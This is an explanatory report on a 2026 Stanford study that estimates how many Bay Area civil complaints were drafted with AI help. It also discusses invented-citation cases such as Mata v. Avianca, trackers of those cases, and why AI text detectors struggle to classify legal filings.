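# AI-drafted lawsuits in Bay Area courts: the 2026 Stanford study and the evidence around it

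## What the Stanford researchers reported, and what a reader needs to know first

On November 19, 2026, researchers at Stanford University reported that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI-assisted drafting. The share was close to zero in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. AI-assisted drafting means a generative AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, wrote or reworked some of the text, whether or not a person then edited it.

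The researchers are from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). Their paper, *Detection Objection*, traces AI-assisted text in four state courts, and they summarized it for general readers in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

Stanford HAI and KQED word the headline finding differently. HAI gives the share for "examined Santa Clara complaints". Rachael Myrow's KQED article, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), gives it for civil lawsuits filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties combined, excluding debt collection cases. These can both be true, but a combined share of more than a third doesn't show how much the two counties differ. "Examined" also limits the claim to complaints the team collected and analyzed,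 whereas "filed this year" sounds like it covers every lawsuit on the docket. HAI's wording is therefore safest for quoting a single county's figure. KQED's wording does include the debt collection exclusion, which should stay in any quotation of its figure because it tells readers which cases the share is based on.

Under either wording, the finding is about signs of AI in the text. The team estimated the share by comparing complaints with filings known to involve AI and with filings older than ChatGPT. They did not ask the plaintiffs how they wrote their complaints. The 2026 figure covers only part of the year because the researchers published it in November.

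### State trial courts, and why the study drew notice

A trial court is where a case starts. Its clerks take in the papers, its judges and juries hear the evidence, and its judges give the first decision, which a higher court may later review. In the United States, federal trial courts mostly hear cases under federal law and some disputes between citizens of different states. State trial courts hear nearly everything else, including evictions, unpaid bills, car accidents, divorces, wills and most crimes. State courts handle about 96% of all legal cases in the country, according to *The who, what, when & how of state courts* from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports those courts and collects their statistics. The center's *Annual Report 2025* puts their caseload at roughly 70 million cases a year. In California the state trial court is the superior court, and each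 county has one.

KQED reported that the researchers call their study the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts. Earlier studies relied on federal records, which are easier to obtain in bulk but cover only a small share of American litigation. One of them, *Pro Se Automation*, draws on roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023 alone, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*.

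Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical reply to an earlier study, notes that the study had already made repeating the work on state court data its first recommendation. The reply presents this as a concern because a new study using the same method would be subject to the same weaknesses in the detection software.

The subject also drew attention because state courts were already short of time and money before chatbots existed. Stanford HAI warns that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm them and delay justice for vulnerable people. The same technology might also help people who cannot get a lawyer. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), Stanford law professor David Engstrom sees "massive access-widening potential" in it, along with serious risks from invented material and bias that would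 fall hardest on low-income Americans.

### What a complaint is, and how it differs from a brief

The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant. According to the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Steps in a Lawsuit*, the plaintiff first files a complaint and a summons, then has a third person deliver both to the defendant. The defendant then files an answer. In the complaint, the plaintiff states who is being sued, what happened, which legal claims follow from it and what the court should order. For example, a homeowner whose new roof leaks would give the date of the contract and the sum paid, describe the damage, claim breach of contract, and ask for the money back.

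*The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (National Center for State Courts, 2015) describes a move away from "notice pleading", which required a plaintiff only to announce the lawsuit, toward "fact pleading", which requires the plaintiff to lay out the facts behind each claim. This makes complaints longer and gives plaintiffs without legal training more to get wrong.

A brief usually comes later, when one side asks the judge for a ruling, such as dismissal of the case. Its writer makes a legal argument and supports it with earlier court decisions. A complaint is mostly the plaintiff's account of what happened, along with the legal claims based on it, and many complaints cite no court decisions.

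This difference affects what evidence of AI use researchers can find. The best-known sign of AI in court papers is the hallucinated citation, in which an AI model cites a court decision that does not exist or invents a quotation from a real one. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases in which courts have dealt with AI-generated errors. By April 2026 it had passed 1,200, with about 800 from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). But a complaint that cites no cases cannot contain a fake citation, so a count of fake citations will miss most AI-assisted complaints.

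To find those, researchers use AI text detectors, software that scores a text by how much it resembles AI-generated writing. The score for a single document is weak evidence, "a limited signal, not a verdict" in the words of Georgetown Law. But researchers can use such scores, or the statistics of word choice, to estimate what share of a whole group of documents is AI-assisted, which is called a prevalence estimate. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) recounts an early example from outside the law, in which researchers estimated that AI models had probably modified 6.5 to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences just after ChatGPT's release. They could estimate this without being able to tell which reviewers had used AI. The Stanford figure for Santa Clara is the same general kind of estimate.

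### Suing without a lawyer

Individuals in the United States may generally bring or defend a civil case without a lawyer. Courts call people who do this self-represented or "pro se" litigants. The National Center for State Courts studied 925,344 civil cases that ended in 2012–13 in ten urban counties and found that in 76% of them at least one side had no lawyer. Stanford HAI put the share at 75% in March 2025.

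Those figures are easy to misread in a discussion of complaints, because the side without a lawyer is usually the defendant. Recent numbers from another state show how lopsided this is. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) separates the people and companies who file from those who respond, for cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026:

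| Type of case | Filing side without a lawyer | Responding side without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| County civil (mostly collection cases) | 17% | 96% |
| District civil | 16% | 61% |
| Domestic relations (divorce, custody and similar) | 76% | 74% |

Outside family law, about one filing party in six in Colorado had no lawyer. The proportions in Santa Clara and San Francisco may well differ, and the Colorado count was taken on one day in July, so some of those parties will have hired a lawyer later. Still, most plaintiffs in ordinary civil cases have a lawyer to write the complaint for them. The Stanford team found a far higher share of AI-assisted complaints among people without lawyers, but the share across all the complaints it examined was more than a third, which would be hard to reach if lawyers were not using AI as well.

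Cost is a major reason people represent themselves. Three-quarters of the judgments in the National Center for State Courts study were for less than $5,200, and a lawyer can easily cost more than that. But going without a lawyer is risky. California Courts' public guide, *Civil cases in California*, warns that even a small mistake can get a plaintiff's case dismissed or, in some situations, force the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees.

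### How a chatbot comes to draft a complaint

California offers fill-in forms for some common disputes. A person suing over an injury can tick boxes and attach a page for a claim such as a defective product or dangerous premises. The Sacramento County Public Law Library tells readers of *Filing a Complaint to Start a Civil Lawsuit in California* that where no form exists, "you will need to research and write the complaint yourself". The complaint goes on numbered 28-line pleading paper and is hard to start for someone who has never seen one.

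A chatbot makes drafting a complaint much easier. The user describes what happened, may paste in a contract and some emails, and asks for a complaint suitable for a California superior court. In about a minute, the model produces a document in the usual format, with a heading for the court and the parties, numbered allegations, named legal claims and a closing list of demands. The user can correct it, ask for a stronger version, or file it as it is. Other people write the whole complaint themselves and use the model only to tidy the language. Lawyers do all of this too. All of these practices count as AI-assisted drafting, though the amount of machine-written text in the final document varies enormously.

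Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, thinks many self-represented litigants use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Some tried to hire a lawyer first. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son Stanley. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none would take the cases. In early 2025, he and Stanley used AI to draft and file the complaints themselves.

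Using AI this way does not in itself break court rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court whose territory includes the Bay Area, tells people without lawyers that they may use AI tools to understand legal terms, organize information and draft text. It adds that they remain responsible for everything they file, including the accuracy of the facts and the legal support for their claims.

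### Three questions that news reports run together

The Stanford estimate bears on whether AI was used. On its own, it doesn't settle whether the document is any good or whether the plaintiff would have sued without AI. Headlines about "AI lawsuits" tend to suggest answers to all three questions, though each needs separate evidence.

Focal News quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who took no part in the study, as saying that "the mere use of AI in drafting a document doesn't imply anything about quality". Ho said that AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worries about arguments that cite only real cases and still do not deserve a judge's trust. A complaint can have the right headings and fluent paragraphs and still fail because the facts do not support a legal claim. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study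 of federal complaints, makes this distinction between "legal formality and legal efficacy", and it found that judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints more often than others. The higher dismissal rate may not be due only to the drafting, since people with weak cases have more trouble finding a lawyer and so more reason to use a chatbot.

The hardest of the three questions is whether AI leads people to sue who otherwise would not, and the headline figure alone does not justify the word "flooding" in Stanford HAI's own title. Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints a year, none of them AI-assisted. If 350 of those plaintiffs start using a chatbot, the AI-assisted share rises to 35%, but the clerks have no more work than before. If instead 540 new plaintiffs arrive, all with chatbot drafts, the share is also about 35%, but the court has 54% more cases. A prevalence estimate cannot distinguish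 the two situations. Doing so requires counts of filings over time and a way to rule out other causes, such as a rise in unpaid debts. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether generative AI is bringing more civil cases into state courts.

The Zhong lawsuits show how the answers can differ within a single case. The family says AI helped draft the complaints. The judges must decide whether the complaints are any good. The father contacted about 80 lawyers and organizations without success, which suggests that the suits might not exist without AI, although someone that persistent might have written the complaints himself.

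## Documented errors: court decisions about invented citations

Before researchers ran detection software on court filings, the main evidence of AI use in litigation came from judges and opposing lawyers who looked up a cited decision and could not find it. These cases are still the strongest proof that someone used AI on a particular document, but they are much less useful for estimating how common AI-assisted drafting is.

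### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against the airline in federal court in Manhattan. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database and the source of the worldwide tally, summarizes the case. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit. The plaintiff's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, used ChatGPT to find precedents for their response. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

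On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they defended the citations after others had challenged them.

Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days.

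Eight days before *Mata*, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two invented decisions, and ordered the litigant to pay fees and costs.

### What gets into the Charlotin database

Charlotin started the database in April 2025. He was teaching law students about the limits of language models and realized there was little data on hallucinations (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

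A decision qualifies if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call.

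Not every entry records a punishment. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and found 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded a fine, an award of fees to the other side or just a warning.

The total rose from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 by the end of December, about 90% of them decided in 2025. The count had passed 1,200 by April 2026 and reached 2,184 on October 10. Robert put it at 2,334 on November 23.

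These totals vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 US cases. At about the same time, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions discussing suspected hallucinations that Lexis had marked with a warning label, and 797 that Westlaw had labeled.

All three collections also draw disproportionately from federal courts. About 720 of Charlotin's 1,058 US cases were federal, although state courts handle nearly all of the country's cases. One likely reason is that federal records are easier to search. Federal dockets and filings are in one central system, and state records have no equivalent (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A fake citation in a Santa Clara contract dispute is therefore probably less likely to reach Charlotin than one in a federal lawsuit.

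### Who filed the invented citations

In October 2026 the database had 1,492 US entries. Vaquill counted 885 (59%) that involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) that involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved expert witnesses, judges or prosecutors. Lee (2026) reports that 64% of the British cases in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* involved self-represented litigants.

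The American split between self-represented litigants and lawyers has hardly changed as the numbers have grown. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 308 entries for self-represented litigants and 208 for lawyers in 2025. Both groups had passed those totals by July 27, 2026, with 405 and 256 entries for the year so far.

These figures don't show that self-represented litigants are more careless with AI than lawyers, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. The two groups may also have different chances of ending up in the database. Lawyers who cite fake cases can face professional discipline, so judges may be more likely to write formal orders about them and to give laypeople only a spoken warning.

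For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford HAI policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries on October 9, 2025, and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. She removed a duplicate and two cases that actually concerned self-represented litigants, leaving 114 cases with court orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders to see which side had filed the bad citations, then looked up the size of each law firm.

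The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some clients had lawyers from more than one firm. Lawyers working alone made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms of two to 25 lawyers made up another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies and probate matters, did not fit either label.

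Small firms dominate this list, but Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. Showing that their lawyers make more mistakes would require comparing their 90% share of the list with their share of all court filings. Pfefferkorn attributes their dominance to heavy caseloads and little support, which make AI tools attractive and leave less time for checking.

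Only 34 of the 114 cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill looked at about five times as many lawyer cases. Of the 117 entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, which is a similar proportion. Some of the other tools were sold specifically to lawyers, including research tools from Westlaw and Lexis.

### Five ways a citation can be wrong

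An American case citation shows where to find a decision. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The parentheses give the court and the year. Any of these parts can be wrong, and so can the writer's account of what the court decided.

Three Princeton researchers sorted the errors in real filings into five types. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the examples below. The last column follows a companion article, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

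| Type of error | Example | Can a database lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong case name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Yes |
| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 when the passage is on page 514 | No |
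| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in the decision | No |
| Real case misdescribed | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about defamation that the decision does not discuss | No |

To look up a citation, the user enters the volume and page and sees which case is printed there. If nothing comes up, the case may be fake. If a different case comes up, the name or the number is wrong. The other three errors involve a real case with a correct citation, so someone has to read the decision to find them. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free lookup on its CourtListener website, which Hicks says covers more than 18 million citations.

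A lookup can mislead even for the first two errors, because a real citation may have no match. The Princeton team collected federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and extracted 27,949 different citations. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI models could do the checking. They put errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from these old briefs and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The models could search CourtListener and the web, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

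Errors are rarer in ordinary filings than in this test, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better. But some of the difficulty is that free databases often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

### How sure a judge can be that AI was involved

A citation to a wholly invented decision is close to proof of AI use, because people very rarely made up cases before chatbots. Liu and colleagues describe those earlier fabrications as rare and cite one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009.

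Smaller citation errors are much weaker evidence of AI drafting. The Princeton checker also found more than ten human errors in the old briefs. One brief gave a decision's volume number as 216 instead of 276. A typo like that can make a lookup return the wrong case or nothing, just as a hallucinated citation can.

Judges often have to infer AI use from the errors themselves. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 321 list the AI tool only as "Implied". Lee, an English barrister, warns that inclusion in his British list does not establish that anyone used AI.

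Some filers deny using AI. In February 2026, an Omaha lawyer told Nebraska's supreme court that he had not used it and had uploaded a working draft by mistake. The justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline, as OPB reported. A brief full of nonexistent cases is hard to explain without AI use, though he may have been telling the truth.

Filings with invented citations were almost certainly written with AI help, so they are useful to researchers who need examples of AI-assisted writing. The Stanford team built its benchmark, PhantomDocket, from such filings.

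### Why the count cannot give a share

An AI-assisted filing reaches the database only if the model makes an error, the person filing misses it, the other side or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. As the UNC Law Library puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". The database therefore leaves out filings by careful users, who catch the errors before filing. It also usually leaves out complaints that cite no cases, because they contain no case citations for the model to invent.

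Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares more than 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023 and recorded in one commercial collection of court records, a ratio of about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, adds that the real number of errors is almost certainly higher because some go unnoticed. The 40 million figure is also incomplete, since state courts alone receive more cases than that in a single year.

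The Stanford estimate for Santa Clara, more than one complaint in three, is over ten thousand times higher than one in 41,000. The figures are compatible because the lower one counts only the times a judge wrote about a serious mistake. Robert quotes Charlotin as saying, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

### What a rising or falling count means

The growth in 2025 could have come from more people using AI, from models making more errors or from courts getting better at catching them. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, because nobody has since found many cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges rarely go back to check the citations in closed cases. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, there is no decision from that year for Charlotin to find.

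Lawyers and judges have probably become more watchful. An *ABA Journal* report from June 2026, quoted by Currier (2026), describes courts admonishing lawyers who failed to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the errors. These rulings give lawyers a strong reason to check the other side's citations as well as their own.

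Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which was once the free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o versions of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer versions also put more citations in each document, so each document has more chances to contain an error.

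The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's figures suggest that it may now be easing. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better AI models and tools.

Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But the whole database had only 712 cases in late December 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. If he finds as many missing decisions from 2026, they could remove much of the drop between the first and third quarters. The fourth-quarter figure is also incomplete, because more than five weeks of the quarter remained.

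The errors may also be getting harder to detect. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A quick lookup will not catch these, so judges are likely to document fewer of them in their decisions.

The decline in fake citations, if real, could come from better models and more careful checking even as more people use AI to write court papers. The Santa Clara complaints in the Stanford study date from the same year that Charlotin's quarterly figures began to fall.

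## AI text detectors, and why legal writing is hard for them

Many complaints cite no cases, so anyone counting the AI-assisted ones has to work from the wording, usually with an AI text detector. The best detectors make very few mistakes on news articles and blog posts. They do much worse on some specialized writing, and the Stanford team found that this includes court filings.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

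Researchers most often measure AI writing with Pangram, a commercial detector from a Brooklyn company of the same name. Recent versions use technology from EditLens, an open model that estimates how heavily an AI model has edited a text. Pangram keeps much of its method private, so the steps of detection are easier to follow in a detector that academics built and described in full. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained several detectors for mathematical papers.

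The team first collected texts of known origin. The human passages came from papers that mathematicians and scientists had submitted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. To get AI versions, they removed each passage from its paper, gave the rest of the paper to one of 15 language models and asked for the missing part. Both versions of a passage cover the same subject, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic and has to learn differences in the writing.

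The team then trained an existing language model to output the probability that a passage was AI-generated. Training compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Nobody gives the model a list of suspicious words, although such words exist. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

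For a long passage, the detector scores overlapping stretches of text and averages the results. The average is a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a passage is flagged as AI-written. Huang and colleagues scored about 350,000 human passages and set the threshold so that only one in a thousand would exceed it. A higher threshold would flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts.

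Pangram works similarly. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes its training as repeated rounds of "hard negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector gets wrong and training it further on them. Pangram also splits a document into windows and gives each one a score and a label. In version 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means human, a score of 0.75 or more means AI, and scores in between mean light or moderate AI assistance, according to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). One published set of cutoffs for EditLens labels text human below 0.16 and AI-generated above 0.63. A score of 0.2 would therefore count as human on Pangram's scale and AI-edited on EditLens's, and neither scale comes from tests on lawsuits.

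### Error rates on everyday writing

The most detailed independent test is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. They had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open-source one. The results below use a threshold of 0.5, and the last column gives the range across the four AI models.

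| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa caught almost all the AI text because it flagged nearly all text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate.

Pangram's results barely depended on the threshold because its scores for human and AI passages were so far apart. When Jabarian and Imas raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of AI passages that Pangram missed rose by at most 2.4 percentage points.

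More recent tests of newer detector versions found similar results. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. On 297 AI passages written from simple prompts, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. In November, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reported that Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.00% and detected 96.7% of fully AI-written documents.

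These numbers are impressive, but neither the six genres in the Chicago test nor the three in Epoch's include legal writing. Each text was also written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, whereas a real complaint may mix the two.

### What happened with mathematics

Even a good detector can miss far more AI text in mathematical proofs than in ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on proofs by five leading AI models, using text extracted from PDFs. Going by Pangram's own labels, it caught 32.4% of the proofs and 69.4% of the surrounding prose in the same kind of paper. EditLens did worse. With its threshold set to allow one false positive in a thousand, its stronger version caught 24.5% of the AI prose and none of the proofs.

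The researchers then ignored Pangram's labels and chose a new threshold from its scores on 3,000 human passages, again allowing one false positive in a thousand. This doubled Pangram's detection rate on proofs to 65.6%. Many AI-written proofs had scored higher than human ones but below the threshold that Pangram had set for other kinds of text. Given the same extracted text, a detector that the team trained on mathematical papers caught 87.7% of the proofs.

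So most of the failure came from the threshold and the training material, and the AI-written proofs did contain detectable signs of AI use. This is mildly encouraging for law, because adjusting a detector to legal text may help it catch much of the AI writing it misses at its standard settings. How much it catches depends on how much human and AI complaints differ.

File format also affected detection. When the team used character-recognition software to turn page images into text, Pangram's labels caught only 25% of the proofs. Complaints usually circulate as PDFs, some of them scans, and California's pleading paper has line numbers down the side that software can mix into the sentences. Masrour and colleagues recommend giving Pangram plain text or Word files where possible, and removing headers and footers first.

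### Why complaints are hard to classify

Stanford HAI gives three reasons why AI text detectors have difficulty with legal writing. Legal writing uses a narrower vocabulary than general speech, and it repeats boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers copy from one document to the next. The companies that make commercial detectors also may not have trained them on legal writing.

AI text detectors rely on the choices a writer makes among many ways of saying something, and a complaint leaves fewer of those choices. Many complaints contain a sentence such as "Plaintiff realleges and incorporates by reference the foregoing paragraphs". A lawyer may have pasted it from an old file, a self-represented litigant may have copied it from a library guide, or a chatbot may have produced it, but the wording is the same, so no detector can tell which. The plaintiff's own account of what happened should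 be more revealing, but it may fill only a few pages.

The third reason is harder to check from outside because Pangram does not publish its training texts. Its list of false positive rates for version 3.3 covers twelve kinds of human writing, including recipes, movie scripts and speeches, but no court filings. The rates range from 0.01% or less for several genres to 0.49% for poetry, so a low rate in one genre does not guarantee a low rate in another. Masrour and colleagues also warn that "templated or automated writing" is more prone to false positives, and much of a typical complaint fits that description.

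The Stanford team mostly had the opposite problem. When it tried Pangram and EditLens on filings with invented citations, both detectors either failed to find the AI writing or needed extensive tuning before they worked, according to HAI. Standard legal phrases can thus cause both kinds of error, by making human writing look AI-generated and AI writing look human.

### From 10% to 98% of the same complaints

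In the Stanford study, researchers ran one detector on a set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County. It flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of them as AI-written, depending on the settings. The complaints were the same each time, so none of the difference came from how people had written them.

HAI reports the range but not the settings that produced its two ends. They may reflect different thresholds or different treatment of intermediate labels, such as "lightly AI-assisted" or "mixed". Researchers differ on whether to count such labels as AI. Huang and colleagues counted Pangram's "mixed" label as AI, while Epoch AI counted only an unqualified "AI" result as a detection.

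Such decisions can greatly change the results, even on ordinary prose. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT, so nearly every flag must be a mistake. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when the researchers counted only its "AI" label. It rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they counted "mixed" verdicts too.

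Results also vary by detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI and half human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of them. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human, and 10 were the reverse.

Still, a range of 88 percentage points is far wider than any in the tests on everyday writing, probably because the scores for complaints do not fall into two well-separated groups. If most complaints score somewhere in the middle, a small change in the cutoff reclassifies hundreds of them.

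Using a detector's raw output, a researcher could have run the same software on the same complaints and reported that AI use in Santa Clara was rare or nearly universal, depending on the setting, without making an arithmetic error. The 2026 complaints alone cannot show which setting is right, because nobody knows how they were written. A researcher needs filings of known origin to check. Complaints from before ChatGPT show how often a setting flags human work, and filings with invented citations show how often it catches AI. The Stanford team used both, with a method called ScoreMix, to reach its estimate.

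Any detector result for court filings should therefore be reported with the detector's version, its threshold, how it treats mixed labels, and its false positive rate on older filings from the same court. Even a well-chosen setting may not work well for long. KQED reports that the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as AI companies train their models to imitate human style.

### Complaints that are part human and part AI

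AI-assisted drafting ranges from a grammar check to a complaint that a chatbot wrote almost entirely. Detectors that measure the amount of editing try to capture this difference, yet a single score can hide it. *MixDetect* (2026) splits the amount of AI editing in a text into two parts, the scope Q (how much of the text the AI changed) and the intensity M (how heavily it changed that part). The overall magnitude is their product:

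S = Q × M

Suppose a chatbot lightly polishes half of a complaint, with an intensity of 0.4. The overall score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it instead writes one fifth of the complaint from scratch, with an intensity of 1, the score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The scores are the same even though the first plaintiff got help with style and the second may have got a whole legal claim.

Light editing by a language model is often enough to trigger a flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. After a language model lightly refined the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after light refinement were 80% and 49%.

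Those researchers treat flags on human-written abstracts refined with AI as a false positive risk, since a person did the original writing. For the Stanford study, the same flags would be correct, because its subject is AI-assisted drafting of any kind. A flag that means AI was used on the text becomes misleading when someone reads it as meaning that AI wrote the lawsuit.

A detector also responds to wording, so its result is weak evidence of who came up with the ideas. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had AI models write documents from full outlines of human work, with instructions to add nothing. Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of these documents. They also asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from AI-generated outlines, and Pangram flagged only 8% of those. A detector will probably flag a filing that ChatGPT wrote up for a self-represented litigant, even if the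 litigant gathered every fact and chose every claim, but not one that a lawyer wrote personally using a legal theory from ChatGPT.

### Non-native English writers

Georgetown Law also cites Stanford research that found detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, who make up part of the self-represented population. If detectors still did this, a study could overstate AI use among people without lawyers because more of them had learned English as a second language.

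The newest evidence suggests that Pangram, at least, now wrongly flags non-native writers less often. Version 3.3 flagged none of the 91 texts by non-native writers from the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. But the company ran this test itself, and 91 texts is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of such texts would still flag none of the 91 about one time in 16. The texts have also been public for years, and Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train a detector on a public benchmark.

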